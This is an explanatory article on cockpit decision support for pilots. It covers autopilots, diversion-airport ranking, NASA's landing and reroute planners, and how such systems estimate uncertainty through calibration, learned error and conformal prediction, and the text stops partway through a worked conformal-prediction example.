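# Machine suggestions and uncertainty displays for airline and other pilots

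## What pilots decide and what cockpit automation does

Cockpit decision support is equipment or software that gathers, analyses or ranks information for a decision that the pilot takes. Examples are a map that marks airports with closed runways and a program that lists the best airports for an emergency landing. An autopilot, by contrast, moves the controls itself. Modern airliners carry a lot of this second kind of automation, and on an uneventful flight it can do almost all the flying from just after take-off until landing, as Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*. This has changed the crew's job, which is now to operate and supervise the equipment, talk to air traffic control and make decisions. These tasks matter most when something goes wrong, because an emergency probably lies outside the conditions that the automation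 can handle.

### From autopilot to electronic flight bag

An autopilot holds or changes the aircraft's path. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains to pilots of smaller aircraft how it works in *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of its *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009). To turn due west, for example, the pilot sets a heading of 270 degrees with a knob and engages the heading mode. The equipment reads the present heading and bank, then computes how far and which way to turn. It selects a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less, and drives the servos, the electromechanical devices that move the control surfaces.

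The autopilot will fly a heading of 270 whether or not that heading is sensible. In heading mode it does not follow any route the pilot has programmed and holds the heading, in the FAA's words, "until fuel starvation". If the pilot sets a climb rate that the engines cannot sustain, the autopilot can raise the nose until the wing stalls. So the pilot chooses the target and the mode, checks on the display that the right mode is active, and stays ready to fly by hand. On most of the light aircraft that the FAA handbook covers, the pilot also sets the engine power, unless the aircraft has an autothrottle.

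A flight director computes the same steering commands as an autopilot and displays them to the pilot. It combines altitude, speed, heading and navigation data into a pair of bars on the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows pitch and bank against the horizon. The pilot steers so that the aircraft symbol meets the bars. The flight director is therefore a command display, which shows what to do, whereas a status display shows only what is happening. With the autopilot off, the pilot acts "very much like an autopilot servo", in the words of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). AOPA ranks flight directors among the most helpful workload-saving devices in the cockpit, but the FAA warns that flying by hand with the director on adds to the pilot's work, because the director needs programming for each manoeuvre. The two views are compatible, because the bars are easy to follow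 once someone has set them up.

The flight management system (FMS) is the computer that holds the route. According to the handbook chapter *Flight Management Systems*, its central job is to build the flight plan and then a four-dimensional trajectory, a path in space with a time at each point. It derives this path from the route's legs, their constraints and the aircraft's performance. An autopilot coupled to the FMS steers towards the next waypoint, and when the aircraft reaches it, the FMS moves on to the one after. The crew still enters the route and changes it in flight. The FAA treats such changes as inevitable when flying on instruments.

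An electronic flight bag is usually a tablet that replaces the charts, manuals and weather printouts pilots used to carry in a case. Under the FAA's *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024), a tablet counts as a flight bag only while it displays an authorized application, such as a chart viewer. The agency sorts these applications by the harm a failure could do. Failure of a Type A application has no effect on safety, and failure of a Type B application, such as a chart viewer, has a minor effect at most. Neither type may replace equipment that the regulations require on board. Anyone who wants to add a new kind of application has to persuade the FAA that its failure would stay within these limits, which restricts how much a crew may depend on advice from a tablet.

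Even with all this equipment working, the crew has to decide whether to keep going to the planned destination and, if not, where else to land.

### Four functions a machine can take over

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, defines automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human formerly did the work. Moving the controls is a function in this sense, but so is collecting weather reports. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the field into four functions in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and later work on decision support leans on their division:

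- Information acquisition is sensing and collecting data.
- Information analysis is combining the data, comparing them with limits and projecting them forward.
- Decision-making is choosing among courses of action.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice.

Designers can automate each function to a greater or lesser extent, and independently of the others.

Which functions a device performs depends on the task. The autopilot performs all four functions for the task "turn to 270 degrees", from reading the compass heading to moving the control surfaces. It performs only the last function for the larger task "choose where the aircraft should go". The table below uses the larger task because that is the one pilots might want advice on.

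| System | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision-making | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Crew, from other instruments | Crew | Crew | Machine |
| Weather radar | Machine detects rain ahead | Machine colours it by intensity; crew judges the threat | Crew | Crew |
| Collision warning | Machine tracks nearby aircraft | Machine predicts whether the paths come too close | Crew, unless the machine issues a resolution advisory | Usually crew |
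| Diversion assistance | Machine collects weather, runway and fuel data | Machine marks problems at each airport | Crew, in some designs from a ranked list | Crew |

A resolution advisory is an instruction such as "climb" or "descend" from an on-board collision avoidance system. This system goes further than weather radar because it selects the manoeuvre before the pilot hears the advisory. Diversion assistance can resemble either one, depending on whether its designers have it only mark problems or also name an airport.

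The model is good for sorting equipment, but Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it can predict how well people will work with a given design. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they ask why design guidance remains committed to a model "of questionable predictive value". A device's place in the table therefore describes what the machine does, but tests with pilots are needed to find out whether the arrangement works well.

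### In the loop or supervising

Human-in-the-loop means that nothing the machine proposes takes effect until a person approves it. A ranked list of airports fits this definition because the aircraft flies on as before until the crew picks one. An engaged autopilot does not, because it acts continuously while the pilot watches and steps in if needed, a role the FAA describes as managerial. A machine that carried out its own proposal unless the pilot objected within ten seconds would not fit either, because it could act without the pilot's approval.

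The flight director can guide either the pilot or the autopilot. With the autopilot off, the pilot has to follow the command bars by hand. Once the pilot engages the autopilot, the same commands go to the servos, which move the controls. Pilots sometimes lose track of which arrangement is in force, and the FAA lists this as a common error. If a pilot wrongly believes that the autopilot is on, neither of them may be following the commands. Supervising the autopilot is also difficult because some modes change by themselves. As an aircraft climbs towards a selected altitude, the autopilot switches from climbing to levelling off. A pilot who changes the settings during that short phase will usually cancel the switch, and the aircraft then climbs through the selected altitude.

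The term "human-in-the-loop" describes who has authority, but the person who has it may still give a decision little thought. A pilot who keeps the aircraft symbol on the flight director's bars by reflex accepts every command without weighing it, and a crew could treat a list of suggested airports the same way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also classifies AI systems by the human's role, from assistance (Level 1) through human-AI teaming (Level 2) to advanced automation (Level 3).

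### The diversion decision

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. It makes a good running example because the pilots make the choice themselves, without help from the autopilot. They must decide whether to divert and, if so, where. Storath and colleagues list bad weather at the destination, a technical failure and a passenger's medical emergency as typical reasons. Diversions are rare. One airline pilot they interviewed recalled four or five in twelve years. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Recommendations* that diversions are also disruptive and expensive for the airline, and that a poor choice can endanger the flight.

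The facts that bear on the choice are scattered. The crew needs to know the flying time to each airport, the fuel left on arrival, the length of the runway, how slippery it is, the current weather, and the forecast for the time of landing. It also needs the Notices to Air Missions (NOTAMs), which report abnormal conditions such as a closed runway, a landing aid out of service or drones nearby. If a passenger has had a heart attack, the distance from the airport to a hospital also matters. Some considerations are not in any database, such as how well the captain knows the airport or how the passengers are coping with the turbulence.

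Pilots have to decode much of this material and do calculations with it. A weather report in one of the mock-ups by Storath and colleagues contains the group 04014KT, which means a wind from 040 degrees at 14 knots. That wind blows towards 220 degrees, 50 degrees off the direction of an aircraft landing due west, so the tailwind is 14 × cos 50°, about 9 knots, and the crosswind is 14 × sin 50°, about 11 knots. Both are within the limits shown in another of their mock-ups, 10 knots for tailwind and 15 for crosswind, though the tailwind is close to its limit. The crew would have to repeat the calculation for other runways and airports while the aircraft keeps moving and burning fuel. In the four-function model, reading the report is acquisition and the trigonometry is analysis. Pilots have tools for parts of this work, but Zhang and colleagues describe them as often cumbersome and not connected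 to one another. According to Storath and colleagues, gathering the information is the most laborious part of a diversion today, and the two airline pilots among their three interviewees saw more value in quick access to it than in a suggested airport.

Good crews look at the airports around them during normal flight and keep a backup plan ready, which some airlines require. This maintains their situation awareness, which human factors researchers define as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

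*Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske and colleagues, 2016) describes how a diversion went wrong over several hours on Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378. On 12 July 2000 the aircraft left Crete for Hannover, and its landing gear would not retract. The crew did not discuss turning back. The aircraft burned far more fuel with the gear down, so the pilots chose Vienna as their alternate. The copilot's calculations then showed less fuel than they had expected, but they continued towards Vienna although there were airports along the way. The engines stopped, and the captain glided the aircraft to a landing 600 metres short of the runway. A few people had minor injuries. The Austrian accident report listed a failure to develop alternative strategies for the fuel problem among the causes.

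Airlines teach a procedure against this kind of fixation. In autumn 1992 Lufthansa set up a working group with psychologists from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and out of it came FOR-DEC, which Hörmann (1994) presented in *FOR-DEC* as a model for training pilots in judgement. Each step answers a question:

- Facts: what is the matter?
- Options: what could we do?
- Risks and benefits: what speaks for and against each option?
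- Decision: which option do we take?
- Execution: how do we share out the work, and in what order?
- Check: is the plan working, and has anything changed?

The hyphen in FOR-DEC marks a pause before the decision, when the crew asks whether anything essential is missing. Soll and colleagues list Lufthansa, Austrian Airlines and Air Europa among its users, and German nuclear power plants require it in exceptional events. British Airways has its own acronym, DODAR. According to the Swiss aviation regulator (BAZL), several such models, including FOR-DEC, describe essentially the same thing.

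FOR-DEC is for problems that leave time to think. If there is a fire on board, the crew should head for the nearest suitable airport, and working through six steps would delay them. Pilots made this point in a questionnaire by Soll and colleagues. Others had told the team that crews sometimes use the procedure to justify a choice they have already made, or skip the final check because they are eager to act. As of 2016, nobody had evaluated how useful FOR-DEC or its alternatives are in real flying, so its wide adoption is not evidence that it works better.

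The steps of FOR-DEC show where a machine could help. Software that collects weather reports helps with the facts, and a marker showing that a runway is wet helps with the risks. A ranked list of airports goes almost directly to the decision, and it may tempt a crew to skip the pause that the hyphen in FOR-DEC stands for. Zhang and colleagues examined this possibility in an experiment with 32 professional pilots.

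### Relying too much or too little

Overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong. The FAA gives the example of a pilot who follows the flight director's bars without checking them against the navigation instruments. If someone has entered the wrong course, the bars guide the pilot accurately along it, because the equipment usually does exactly what it is programmed to do.

Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting the machine's output when it is correct. For example, a diversion assistant might correctly mark an airport's only long runway as closed. The captain, who landed there last week, might assume the data is out of date and head for the airport anyway.

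Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of seeking and checking information oneself. The altitude alerter is an old example, though the FAA calls the problem primary-secondary task inversion. Regulators required the device on commercial jets in the early 1970s because crews too often flew through the altitude assigned by air traffic control. It sounds a tone as the aircraft nears the selected altitude. Deviations became less common, but some pilots stopped watching the altimeter and waited for the tone. This habit did no harm on flights when the tone came on time, but when pilots missed it, or had set 11,000 feet instead of 10,000, they had no other check to catch the mistake. Most airlines now have pilots call out the approaching altitude before the alerter sounds.

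Pilots may also have a legal reason to follow a machine, regardless of how good it is. One pilot whom Storath and colleagues interviewed said a certified system would be useful in court, because the pilot could show the judge a screenshot of the advice. A crew in doubt would then find it legally safer to follow the suggestion.

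## How the machine computes a suggestion

A program that suggests a diversion airport uses much of the same information as the crew. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and fuel from the avionics, and gets weather reports, runway data and NOTAMs from a database or a data link. It removes airports that the aircraft cannot reach or use, scores and sorts the rest, and shows the top few. Designs differ in how strictly they remove options. The diversion assistant that Zhang and colleagues built for their experiment keeps airports that fail a criterion in its table and highlights the failed values in red.

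### Scoring and ranking airports

The assistant ran on a tablet next to a flight simulator. It took live flight data from the simulator, but the researchers had entered the weather and airport facilities for each scenario beforehand. The pilot selected the type of emergency, which loaded suitable criteria, such as a minimum amount of fuel on arrival. The assistant then scored every airport and recommended up to three. Pilots could edit the criteria.

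The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Each s is a subscore for how well the airport does on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The subscores are piecewise linear, so their graphs are made of straight segments with different slopes. The slope is steeper on the wrong side of the limit, so an airport loses more by missing a criterion than it gains by beating it. Zhang and colleagues tuned the function by hand.

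In this invented example, the machine scores three airports on three criteria: a flying time of at most 40 minutes, a runway of at least 2,000 metres and a crosswind of at most 20 knots. The margin is the distance from the limit divided by the limit, so a flying time of 20 minutes has a margin of (40 − 20) / 40 = 0.5. The subscore equals the margin if the margin is positive, and three times the margin if it is negative. Flying time has a weight of 3, and the other two criteria each have a weight of 1. The table gives each subscore in brackets.

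| Invented airport | Flying time | Runway | Crosswind | Score, time weight 3 | Score, time weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 20 min (0.5) | 2,200 m (0.1) | 18 kt (0.1) | **1.7** | 1.2 |
| Birch | 36 min (0.1) | 3,000 m (0.5) | 8 kt (0.6) | 1.4 | **1.3** |
| Cedar | 16 min (0.6) | 3,000 m (0.5) | 28 kt (−1.2) | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Alder ranks first with a score of 3 × 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.7. Cedar is the closest and has a long runway, but its crosswind is 8 knots over the limit. If a missed criterion did not count triple, Cedar would score 1.9 and rank first.

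If the designer lowers the weight of flying time from 3 to 2, Birch overtakes Alder, even though nothing about the airports has changed. The order switches at a weight of 2.25, but a crew that sees only the ranked list cannot tell how close the program's weight is to that point. Changing a limit can also switch the order. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 16-knot crosswind, which may matter little normally but be critical after an engine failure. If an engine failure lowered the crosswind limit in the invented example to 15 knots, Birch would beat Alder by about 1.3 to 1.0 even with the original weights.

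In a weighted sum, a big enough advantage can also make up for any failing. With a time weight above 9, Cedar would come first even though its crosswind is over the limit. To enforce a limit without exception, a designer has to remove the airports that break it before scoring.

### Searching for a route

A program can score every airport within range because there are only so many of them. There are infinitely many routes, so a route planner first has to decide which ones to consider. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, describe a simple way of doing this. Their planner helps a helicopter pilot fly to a series of targets around circular areas of bad weather, and it considers only routes with at most one turn on the way to each target. It works in three steps:

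1. It lays a grid of 201 by 101 points over the area between the helicopter and the target, which gives 20,301 possible turning points.
2. For each point, it checks whether the path from the helicopter through that point to the target enters bad weather.
3. If the path is safe, it calculates how much longer it is than the direct line.

Suppose the target is 10 km away and the turning point lies 3 km to the side of the halfway mark. Each leg is then √(5² + 3²), about 5.8 km, and the detour adds about 1.7 km. All the turning points that add the same distance form an ellipse around the helicopter and the target.

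Friesen and colleagues built two displays on this grid. The advisory display picks the safe point with the shortest detour and draws the route through it. The constraint-based display shades all the safe turning points and draws ellipses for detours of 1, 2, 3 and 4 km, and the pilot picks a point. Both displays use the same computation, but which one pilots used affected how well they decided.

The best route sometimes runs through a gap between two weather areas and needs two turns. Neither display can find such a route, so both lead the pilot all the way around the weather. Friesen and colleagues set this limit on purpose, so that pilots could quickly learn what the planner could not do. Checking every possibility also takes much more computation as routes get more complicated. Choosing two turning points from the same grid gives about 412 million ordered pairs. Planners for longer and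 more complex routes therefore search only some of the possibilities.

### NASA's Emergency Landing Planner

In 1989 an engine on United Airlines flight 232 broke apart and severed the hydraulic lines, leaving the crew to steer the DC-10 with the thrust of the other two engines. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived. Accidents of this kind prompted research into controllers that keep a damaged aircraft flyable. The crew still has to decide where to land. *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, 2009) presents a program for this decision that ranks runways, each with a route to it, by the expected number of deaths on board and on the ground.

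The planner treats terrain as a hard obstacle, which no route may cross. Thunderstorms, icing, turbulence, built-up areas and restricted airspace are soft obstacles, which a route may cross at a higher risk. For a leg of D nautical miles through weather of severity S, from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme), the probability of keeping control is:

P(leg) = (P(stable) × 0.9^S)^D

P(stable) is the probability that the aircraft, in its damaged state, stays under control for one mile in clear air. The planner multiplies the probabilities of all the legs and includes a factor for each turn, because a damaged aircraft may be hard to turn. It then multiplies the chance of failure by the number of people on board to get the expected deaths en route. The approach and landing have separate formulas, which include cloud, visibility, the number of people living under the approach path, the runway and the local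 emergency services. The rule for runway length is 40 feet for every knot of groundspeed at touchdown. An aircraft that lands at 180 knots into a 20-knot headwind needs about 6,400 feet, and up to twice that if the runway is slippery.

These probabilities are rough. For an undamaged airliner in extreme weather, the formula gives 0.9⁵, or about 0.59 per mile, so the chance of still being in control after five miles is 7%. Meuleau and colleagues accept that 0.59 may be too low. They wanted a number that would steer routes away from storms and did not intend to show it to pilots, so the ranking is more meaningful than the risk estimates behind it.

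In one of their test cases, a damaged aircraft is over north-eastern Arizona, near a line of thunderstorms. The planner ranks runway 03 at Flagstaff first, with a route around the storms. The opposite direction, runway 21, is closer and has a better wind, but the aircraft would have to fly through the storms to reach the start of the approach. When the researchers reduced the aircraft's range, the detour became too long and the planner ranked the runways at Winslow highest. Winslow also came first when they made the aircraft harder to control, because the routes there are more direct.

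The planner that Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues (2011) tested in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* finds routes through a network of 1,000 points, each connected to its 100 nearest neighbours. The first of several earlier attempts divided the sky into blocks of one square mile by 1,000 feet, which produced two to three million blocks, slow searches and zigzag paths. The tested version searches its network with A*, a standard algorithm that always extends the route with the lowest total of risk so far and estimated risk still to come. A* usually examined only about a fifth of the 100,000 connections. A second, local search then smooths the path. The ranked list is ready in under six seconds, so the planner can refresh it as the aircraft moves.

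In 2010 five airline crews tried the planner in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Over two days, each crew flew 16 runs in which the aircraft had damage to a wing, the horizontal stabiliser or the vertical stabiliser. In some runs the crew had the full planner. In others it had only a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, or a list ranked by risk that left out routes and the weather on the way.

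The planner helped most in bad weather. In a few particularly hard cases, crews with the basic list took more than 20 minutes to decide, compared with four or five minutes with the planner. In mild weather it brought no measurable improvement, because a large airport with a long runway was usually nearby and easy to find. The pilots still preferred it and felt it reduced their workload. The severity of the damage made no difference, which surprised the researchers. They suspect the adaptive controller kept the aircraft so steady that crews had time to work out the options themselves.

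Several crews in the experiment ignored the ranking and chose Colorado Springs for its 13,000-foot runway. The planner had ranked it low because of blowing snow, visibility of one mile and a strong crosswind. Almost all of these crews lost control and crashed. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long but had good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews that chose it generally landed safely. This supports the risk model, but the evidence is thin because there were only five crews. The pilots also got to know the scenarios and grew tired on the second afternoon, and Meuleau and colleagues describe many of their results as anecdotal.

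### NASA's Traffic Aware Planner

The Traffic Aware Planner is for normal flights. It looks for route or altitude changes that would save fuel, time or overall cost, and that air traffic control is likely to approve. The crew picks one and asks the controller for it. If the planner finds no saving, the flight continues on its existing route.

The planner runs on electronic flight bag hardware connected to the avionics and the internet. It reads the aircraft's state and route and receives the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. It also downloads wind forecasts, weather and the hours when restricted airspace is active. According to NASA, a "pattern-based genetic algorithm" processes 400 to 800 possible reroutes a minute. A genetic algorithm starts with a set of candidates, keeps the better ones, combines and alters them to make new candidates, and repeats. The display offers a change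 of path, a change of altitude and a combination of both, each with the predicted effect on time and fuel.

Because the saving is the difference between two predictions, small errors in either one matter. Wing, Burke and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Implementation and Operational Use of TASAR in Alaska Airlines Flight Operations*, checked the predictions before pilots began to use them. They ran the planner on three Boeing 737-900ERs during passenger flights without showing the crews its output. Its fuel predictions were about as accurate as the preflight plan's, and its ground speed predictions were as accurate as the flight management system's. The fuel comparison covered less than 12 hours of flight. Alaska's pilots then used the planner from 24 July 2018 to 30 April 2019, the period that Henderson, Wing and Ballard (2019) cover in *Alaska Airlines TASAR Operational Evaluation*.

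The software saved fuel, but the amount is less certain. APiJET, which sells a version of it as Digital Winglets, puts the saving in testing with Alaska at 2% of fuel, or about 280 pounds a flight, according to NASA's *Digital Winglets for Real Time Flight Paths*. Before the trial, a simulation in Henderson's *Annualized TASAR Benefit Estimate for Alaska Airlines Operations* (2015) had predicted savings of 8,000 to 12,000 gallons per aircraft per year. At 280 pounds a flight, an aircraft would save that much in roughly 190 to 290 flights, far fewer than a 737 usually makes in a year. The company's figure is therefore well above the simulation's, unless it covers only flights on which crews used the software. *Environmental Benefits Assessment of the Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests Concept* (Underwood and Ballard, 2021) says the trial confirmed NASA's estimates of the cost savings.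 It also estimates that using the software on US domestic flights would cut the country's aviation emissions by 0.13% to 0.51%, assuming that only modern jets at the ten largest airlines carried it.

The commercial version now runs on remote servers instead of on the aircraft, and its suggestions go to the airline's dispatcher before they reach the pilot, GeekWire reports. It still uses NASA's genetic algorithm and now also suggests speeds, according to APiJET's *First in Real-Time 4D Flight Path Optimization*.

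### Which of these systems use machine learning

None of the four systems gets its suggestions from machine learning, in which a program derives its rules or weights from data. Zhang and colleagues call their assistant AI, but they set its weights by hand and say that it is not machine learning. The helicopter planner checks every point on a grid. The Emergency Landing Planner combines A* with hand-written risk formulas. The Traffic Aware Planner searches for a good route with a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate routes by trial and selection, and it predicts fuel and time with a model of the aircraft's performance.

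Würfel, Djartov and colleagues, in *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System*, propose a machine-learning core for choosing an alternate airport. They favour a learning classifier system, which learns a set of if-then rules, because people can understand these rules more easily than the inner workings of most other models. Their paper describes a concept and an early design.

Diversions are difficult for machine learning. They are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and Zhang and colleagues point out that most diversion decisions have no inherently right answer. A designer therefore has to decide what the program should learn to imitate, which is another form of the problem of choosing weights.

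Hand-written rules have the advantage that an engineer can trace a bad suggestion to the number that caused it, but a pilot in an emergency cannot do this. Zhang and colleagues think the diversion assistant uses so many criteria that it is as hard to see why an airport ranked first as it would be with a deep neural network.

### Where the computation goes wrong

A program can only use the data it has, and the assistant in the diversion experiment has no data on traffic. In one scenario, a power cut closes Hamburg airport about an hour before a flight is due to land there. The assistant ranks Hanover first, which is Hamburg's usual alternate and has good ground connections for the passengers. But every other flight to Hamburg also has to divert, and Hanover filled up in the real event behind the scenario. Four airline pilots who reviewed the scenario beforehand raised this problem without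 prompting and considered Berlin, Dresden or Leipzig instead.

The researchers deliberately gave the helicopter planner a similar gap. In some runs, a new area of bad weather appears on the map, but the route calculation leaves it out. The advisory display can then draw its suggested route through weather that the pilot can see on the same screen.

Even with complete data, the weights may not match the crew's priorities. In another diversion scenario, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The assistant suggests Casablanca, the closest airport. The four reviewing pilots preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife, whichever was faster, because it would be easier to continue the flight from there and they expected better medical care. The assistant calculated correctly, but it did not score these considerations, and the pilots were willing to fly somewhat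 longer for them.

Meuleau and colleagues at NASA found flaws of this kind in their risk model. After the simulator runs, they wanted to give more weight to crosswinds and gusts for aircraft with rudder damage, and to touchdown speed, because tyres can burst on a fast landing. They had also left out rough terrain near the approach path, which the pilots took into account.

Inputs can also be late, noisy or missing. On Alaska's aircraft, a wiring omission forced the Traffic Aware Planner to take some of its air data from a substitute source, which made its Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to that of sound, noisy. The software treated each change of 0.01 as a flight plan change by the crew, discarded its reroutes and started again, so it rarely produced any. The fuel weight arrived in steps of 40 pounds. If a step came between the prediction for the current route and the one for the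 alternative, the apparent saving jumped. In a NASA article, Wing gives 50 pounds as an example of a small saving worth having, so one step could hide most of such a saving or create a false one. Without an internet connection, the planner had no wind data and offered no reroutes, which was the safest of the three faults because it could not mislead anyone. The engineers corrected the first two faults in the software before pilots started using it.

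A suggestion can go out of date while the crew is discussing it. In one run with a damaged left wing, the planner's initial route to the chosen runway began with a right turn. By the time the pilots had decided, that turn was no longer practical, because the aircraft had moved on and was hard to turn to the right. The planner had updated its route by then, but it still relied on a fixed description of what the damaged aircraft could do. Meuleau and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that this description is complete. In their example, an aircraft loses lift on a damaged left wing and tends to roll left. If that wing is also leaking fuel, it gets lighter, and after a while the aircraft tends to roll right. The better crosswind direction for landing therefore depends on how long the flight to the runway takes.

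## How the machine estimates its own uncertainty

In the invented airport ranking, Alder came first with a crosswind of 18 knots, 2 knots under the limit. The program treated the 18 knots as exact. Suppose it is a forecast, and past forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 knots. The limit is then half a standard deviation above the forecast, so the crosswind has a 31% chance of exceeding it. At Birch, where the forecast is 8 knots, the chance is about 0.1%. The ranked list doesn't show this difference, and a machine needs an estimate of its own errors to show it.

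The errors come from three sources:

- Sensor readings are never exact. A GPS position, for example, may be several metres off.
- Forecasts can be wrong even when every instrument is accurate, because the wind may change before the aircraft arrives. Comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed gives an idea of the size of this error.
- The model, meaning the formula or neural network that turns the inputs into an output, may be wrong. Its formula may be too crude, or its training examples may not have included the present situation. This error is the hardest to estimate, because the estimate often comes from the same model.

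### Position error against the accuracy a route requires

Airliner navigation systems already estimate their own position error and alert the pilot when it is too large. The system calculates a position and a circle around it that should contain the aircraft with 95% probability. The circle's radius is called the estimated position error, or estimated position uncertainty. The 95% figure matches the international definition given in *EPU (1)*, a glossary entry from Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC.

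A US National Park Service note, *EPE is Estimated Positional Error (horizontal)*, has a simple formula for GPS:

95% radius = 2 × HDOP × URA

URA is the expected error in the measured distance to a satellite, and HDOP is a factor that accounts for how the satellites are spread across the sky. If URA is 4 metres and HDOP is 1.5, the radius is 12 metres.

The acceptable navigation error depends on the route. Under required navigation performance (RNP), each route or procedure has an accuracy value in nautical miles, and aircraft must stay within that distance of the centreline for at least 95% of the flight time. According to the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, the value is 10 or 4 over oceans, 2 en route, 1 near airports and typically 0.3 on final approach. Some approaches that need special authorization go down to 0.1. Since 0.3 nautical miles is 556 metres, a GPS error of 12 metres is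 well within that limit. RNP also requires the equipment to monitor its own performance and alert the pilot when it falls short.

Garmin's *Required Navigation Performance (RNP)* display shows the caution "UNABLE RNP" and turns the required value from magenta to amber when the estimated error exceeds that value. The alert can appear even if the error has not grown, because the requirement can become stricter during the flight. An estimated error of 0.5 nautical miles meets a requirement of 1 but not one of 0.3, and the system usually switches to a stricter value one mile before the waypoint that needs it.

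The comparison covers only part of the total error. The FAA's *AC 90-105A* (2016) distinguishes errors in estimating the position, steering along the path, and defining the path. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. An aircraft with a position error of 0.05 nautical miles and a steering error of 0.25 has a total error of √(0.05² + 0.25²), or about 0.255 nautical miles. Nearly all of this is steering error, which the position circle does not include, so the pilot also has to watch the deviation from the path.

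The circle can also be in the wrong place. In spoofing, someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals, and the receiver calculates a position from them. The estimated error may stay small while the position is miles off, because it is calculated as if the signals were genuine. The FAA (2015) warned that spoofing could put a wrong position on the primary flight displays without any flag, and described receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) as only partially effective against it. RAIM uses more satellites than a position fix needs and checks whether all the measured distances agree, which detects one faulty satellite but may miss a consistent set of false signals.

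Spoofing and jamming have become common near conflict zones. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, cites an industry count that rose from about 300 incidents a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 in August. Pilots therefore need evidence from outside the position calculation. The FAA's updated guide lists clock shifts, disagreement between position sources and false terrain warnings as signs of interference, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*.

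### Confidence and calibration

A neural network that looks for a runway in a camera image usually gives each detection a confidence between 0 and 1. The network is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(output is right | confidence = p) = p

So among all the outputs with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. Engineers check this by grouping outputs of similar confidence and counting how many are right. In this invented example, a detector has produced 200 outputs:

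| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 33 | 66% | 6 points |
| 80% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 8 points |
| 95% | 100 | 84 | 84% | 11 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each group. Here it is 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 11 = 9 percentage points. Comparing overall average confidence (82.5%) with overall accuracy (76.5%) would give a gap of only 6 points, because the detector's underconfidence in the lowest group partly cancels its overconfidence in the other two. The 95% group matters most to a pilot because its outputs seem safest to accept, and 16 of the 100 are wrong.

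Calibration alone does not make a confidence estimate useful. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rain forecast with the same probability every day of the year. If that probability matches the yearly share of rainy days, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. It lacks what forecasters call sharpness. A sharp forecast gives narrow ranges or probabilities near 0 and 1.

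When a network estimates a position, such as the pixel where a runway corner lies, it is well calibrated if the true position falls inside its 95% region 95% of the time, inside its 50% region half the time, and so on for every other percentage.

### Learning to predict the error

A network can learn to output its own expected error. For each coordinate it gives a best estimate and a standard deviation σ, and during training it receives a penalty that depends on both. If the estimate is off by e, the penalty is, apart from a constant,

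e² / (2σ²) + ln σ

Suppose the error is 2 pixels. With σ = 1 the penalty is 2.0, because the network was overconfident. With σ = 4 it is about 1.5, because the stated range was too wide. The penalty is lowest, about 1.2, at σ = 2, where the stated error equals the real one. Over many images, training therefore pushes σ towards the typical size of the error on images of that kind.

The resulting uncertainty estimates are often still slightly off, but engineers can correct them using images they kept out of training. Valentin and colleagues found their network a little overconfident and calculated that increasing every σ by about 20% would fix this on their validation images. Such a correction adjusts the overall level of confidence but does not identify the images whose difficulty the network underestimates.

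An ensemble estimates how much of the error comes from the model itself. Engineers train several networks separately on the same task and compare their outputs. If five networks put a runway corner within a pixel of each other, the estimate is probably good, and if they put it 40 pixels apart, at least some of them are wrong. But networks trained on the same data can agree on the same mistake. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that the method takes a lot of computation, because engineers have to train every network and the aircraft has to run them all in real time. They also compared two runway detectors on the same images and found no clear correlation between their performance, which suggests that a second network can add information.

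### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any finished model into a range with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a program predicts how much fuel will be left at landing, and its designers want a range that is wrong at most 10% of the time. They proceed as follows:

1. They stop changing the program and collect 19 flights that they did not use to build it.
2. For each flight they calculate a score, here the difference between predicted and actual fuel, ignoring the sign.
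3. They sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
4. They calculate the rank of the cut-off, (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of flights and α is the error rate. This gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 240 kg.
5. On a new flight the program predicts 2,400 kg, and the display gives a range of 2,160 to 2,640 kg.

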